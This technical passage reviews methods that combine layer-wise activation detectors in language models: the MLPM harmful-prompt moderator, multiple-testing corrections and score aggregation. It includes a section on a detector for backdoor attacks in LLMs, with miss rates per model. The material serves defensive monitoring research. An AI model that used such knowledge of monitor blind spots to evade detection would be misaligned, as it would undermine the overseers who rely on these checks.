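Chrabąszcz and colleagues learn how much to rely on each layer instead of choosing one. At each layer, the February 2026 version of their multi-layer prototype moderator (MLPM) fits one Gaussian to the last-token activations of benign prompts and another to those of harmful prompts, with a shared covariance. It estimates the inverse covariance with a ridge-type estimator, so it works with fewer examples than dimensions. Each layer produces a probability that the prompt is harmful, and MLPM combines these probabilities in a weighted sum. It learns the weights with a penalty on their absolute size, which sets many of them to zero.

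Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the covariance and the extra layers separately. The table gives F1 averaged over eight sets of prompts:

| Distance | Layers | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Last | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Euclidean | Several | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis | Last | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis | Several | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

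Switching to the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer raised scores by 5.8 to 10.4 points, and then adding layers raised them by only another 0.6 to 3.4. The covariance seems to matter much more here than in HERALD, where leaving it out lowered the score by half a point. This may be because HERALD trains a small network on its projections, which can make up for a poor direction. The averages also include two sets with no benign prompts, on which a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect F1.

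MLPM reached an F1 of 84.0 to 87.1 with 1,000 training prompts, and the full training set added 1.9 to 3.1 points. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 prompts give γ of about 4, so these results depend on the ridge term. With 100 prompts, MLPM's F1 was 79.2 to 85.7, and a simpler single-layer method scored higher than MLPM on Qwen3-8B (80.4 against 79.2).

The largest weights were on the middle layers in Mistral, Llama and Qwen3, though somewhat earlier in Llama, and on the final layers in OLMo2. Using a few layers together worked better than using one or all of them. Chrabąszcz and colleagues interpret the weights as each layer's importance, but this kind of penalty often keeps one of several similar layers and drops the others almost arbitrarily. A different training sample could therefore move the weight to a neighbouring layer even if the information stays in the same place.

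The layer weights are also learned on the whole training set, which apparently includes the prompts used to fit the Gaussians. A layer that overfits separates those prompts better than new ones and can receive too much weight. Learning the weights from leave-one-out scores would avoid this.

Learned weights also depend on the anomalies in the training data. In the X-ray experiments, Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned the weights for squares and for rings, and the best weights for one worsened detection of the other.

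### Combining layers without harmful examples

A designer who has no harmful examples can flag an input if any layer flags it. If each of L layers has a 1% false alarm rate, the combined rate can be anywhere from 1%, when all the layers flag the same harmless inputs, to L%, when no two layers flag the same one. It would be 27.5% for 32 layers whose false alarms are independent.

Anthony and Kamnitsas tried this rule with four detectors, each covering one part of the network. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal images correctly accepted. On images with pacemakers and images of women together, the rule scored 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a weighted sum of all layers. However, they tuned the four thresholds on the anomalies themselves and describe the result as an upper bound.

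The Bonferroni correction keeps the combined false-alarm rate across L layers at or below α by limiting each layer's rate to α/L. It works however the layers depend on each other. For α = 1% and 32 layers, each layer's limit is 0.03125%, and a conformal p-value that low requires at least 3,199 held-out benign inputs.

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a correction that also rewards agreement between layers. They compute a conformal p-value at each layer and sort the values from smallest to largest. The input counts as anomalous if, for any i, the i-th smallest value satisfies

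p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ αi / [(1 + ε) L (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L)]

The sum in the denominator allows for any dependence between layers. The extra factor 1 + ε allows for random variation in the held-out sample. If that sample is large enough, the false alarm rate given the sample is at most α with a chosen probability, whereas the usual conformal guarantee holds only on average over samples.

For 32 layers, the sum is 4.06. Even with ε close to zero, detecting an anomaly visible at only one layer requires a p-value of 0.0077%, four times stricter than Bonferroni, and at least 12,987 held-out inputs. The rule is easier to satisfy than Bonferroni only when at least five layers have low p-values, so it suits anomalies that produce moderately low p-values at many layers.

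Magesh and colleagues compared using five layers of a CIFAR-10 network with using only the second-to-last layer, at a 10% false alarm rate. Using five layers raised detection from 83% to 88% on house numbers and from 85–91% to 97–98% on three other image sets. Their held-out images came from the network's own training set, which can make a threshold too low for new images. The measured false alarm rates still stayed within the bound, perhaps because the correction is conservative.

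A simple sum of layer scores can miss an anomaly that raises some scores and lowers others. Magesh and colleagues give an example with two independent scores, in which an anomaly raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1, leaving the sum unchanged. Averaging can also do badly when the scores have different scales. In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, averaging the Mahalanobis scores of all layers gave a mean AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.92 for the last layer alone. An isolation forest, which detects unusual patterns among the layer scores, reached 0.94.

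*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* combines its layer scores with a second Mahalanobis distance. Because this distance has one dimension per layer, its covariance matrix has only 28 to 48 rows, and 200 clean prompts are enough to estimate it with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The table compares the combination with a single layer near the end of the network, averaged over 14 backdoors per model:

| Model | Attacks missed, one layer | Attacks missed, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
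|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Combining layers clearly helped only on Qwen2.5-7B, where the single-layer detector missed 70% of attacks with one of the backdoors. On Gemma, the single-layer detector missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms than the combination. The main benefit of combining layers was to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one.

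The intended false alarm rate was 10%, but the combined detector exceeded it in 53 of the 56 tests. The paper attributes this to random variation from using only 200 prompts. Random variation would normally push some rates above 10% and others below it, unless the tests all used the same prompts. A bias is also likely, because the leave-one-out step refits only the combination of layers, so each calibration prompt still helps to set the means and variances that determine its own layer scores. With 200 prompts and Gaussian activations, this makes the squared layer scores of new prompts about 2% higher on average than those of the calibration prompts.

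A designer can avoid correcting for multiple layers by reducing each input to one number before setting the threshold. That number could be the largest layer score after each layer's scores are standardised using means and standard deviations from separate benign prompts. Ranking it against the same number for held-out benign inputs gives the ordinary conformal guarantee, however the layers' scores depend on each other. A 1% target then needs 99 held-out inputs instead of thousands.

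### Testing whether a layer ranking survives a refit

A ranking of layers is worth acting on if it reappears when both the fitting data and the test data are new. The following procedure checks this:

1. Divide the benign and harmful prompts into two halves, keeping prompts from the same template, conversation or source together. The halves must not overlap, unlike the random selections in HERALD's stability test.
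2. Within each half, set aside some prompts for testing and fit a detector at every layer to the rest. Fix the token position and the rule for choosing the shrinkage in advance.
3. Compute the AUROC at every layer, and the detection rate at a threshold from held-out benign prompts. Do this separately for each kind of anomaly.
4. Choose the best layer in the first half and look up its result in the second. Compare it there with a layer named in advance, such as the middle one. Then swap the halves.
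5. Estimate the uncertainty of that difference by resampling the test prompts. The software package *pROC* does this by drawing prompts with replacement 2,000 times and recomputing both AUROCs on each draw. Both layers must use the same drawn prompts, so that their shared errors cancel.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with several random divisions, because resampling the test prompts does not show how much the fits themselves vary.

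The correlation between the two halves' AUROC curves is a useful summary. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true AUROC across layers. Ignoring variation in the fits, the expected correlation is about

τ² / (τ² + SE²(1 − ρ))

With 50 benign and 50 harmful test prompts in each half and ρ = 0.8, the correlation is 0.81 if τ is 0.03 but 0.33 if τ is 0.01. With 500 of each, the correlation for τ = 0.01 rises to 0.83. A low correlation in a small test may therefore mean either that the layers hardly differ or that there were too few prompts to tell. In both cases, there is little reason, based on these data, to prefer the layer that scored best.

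Halving the data also doubles γ, which narrows the real gaps between layers. The designer can check for this by refitting with different numbers of examples while keeping the test prompts fixed. For the plain detector on Gaussian activations, the gaps should widen as n grows, but the layers should stay in the same order. If the order changes by more than the resampling error, the likely causes are shrinkage that suits some layers better than others, or activations that do not fit the Gaussian model.
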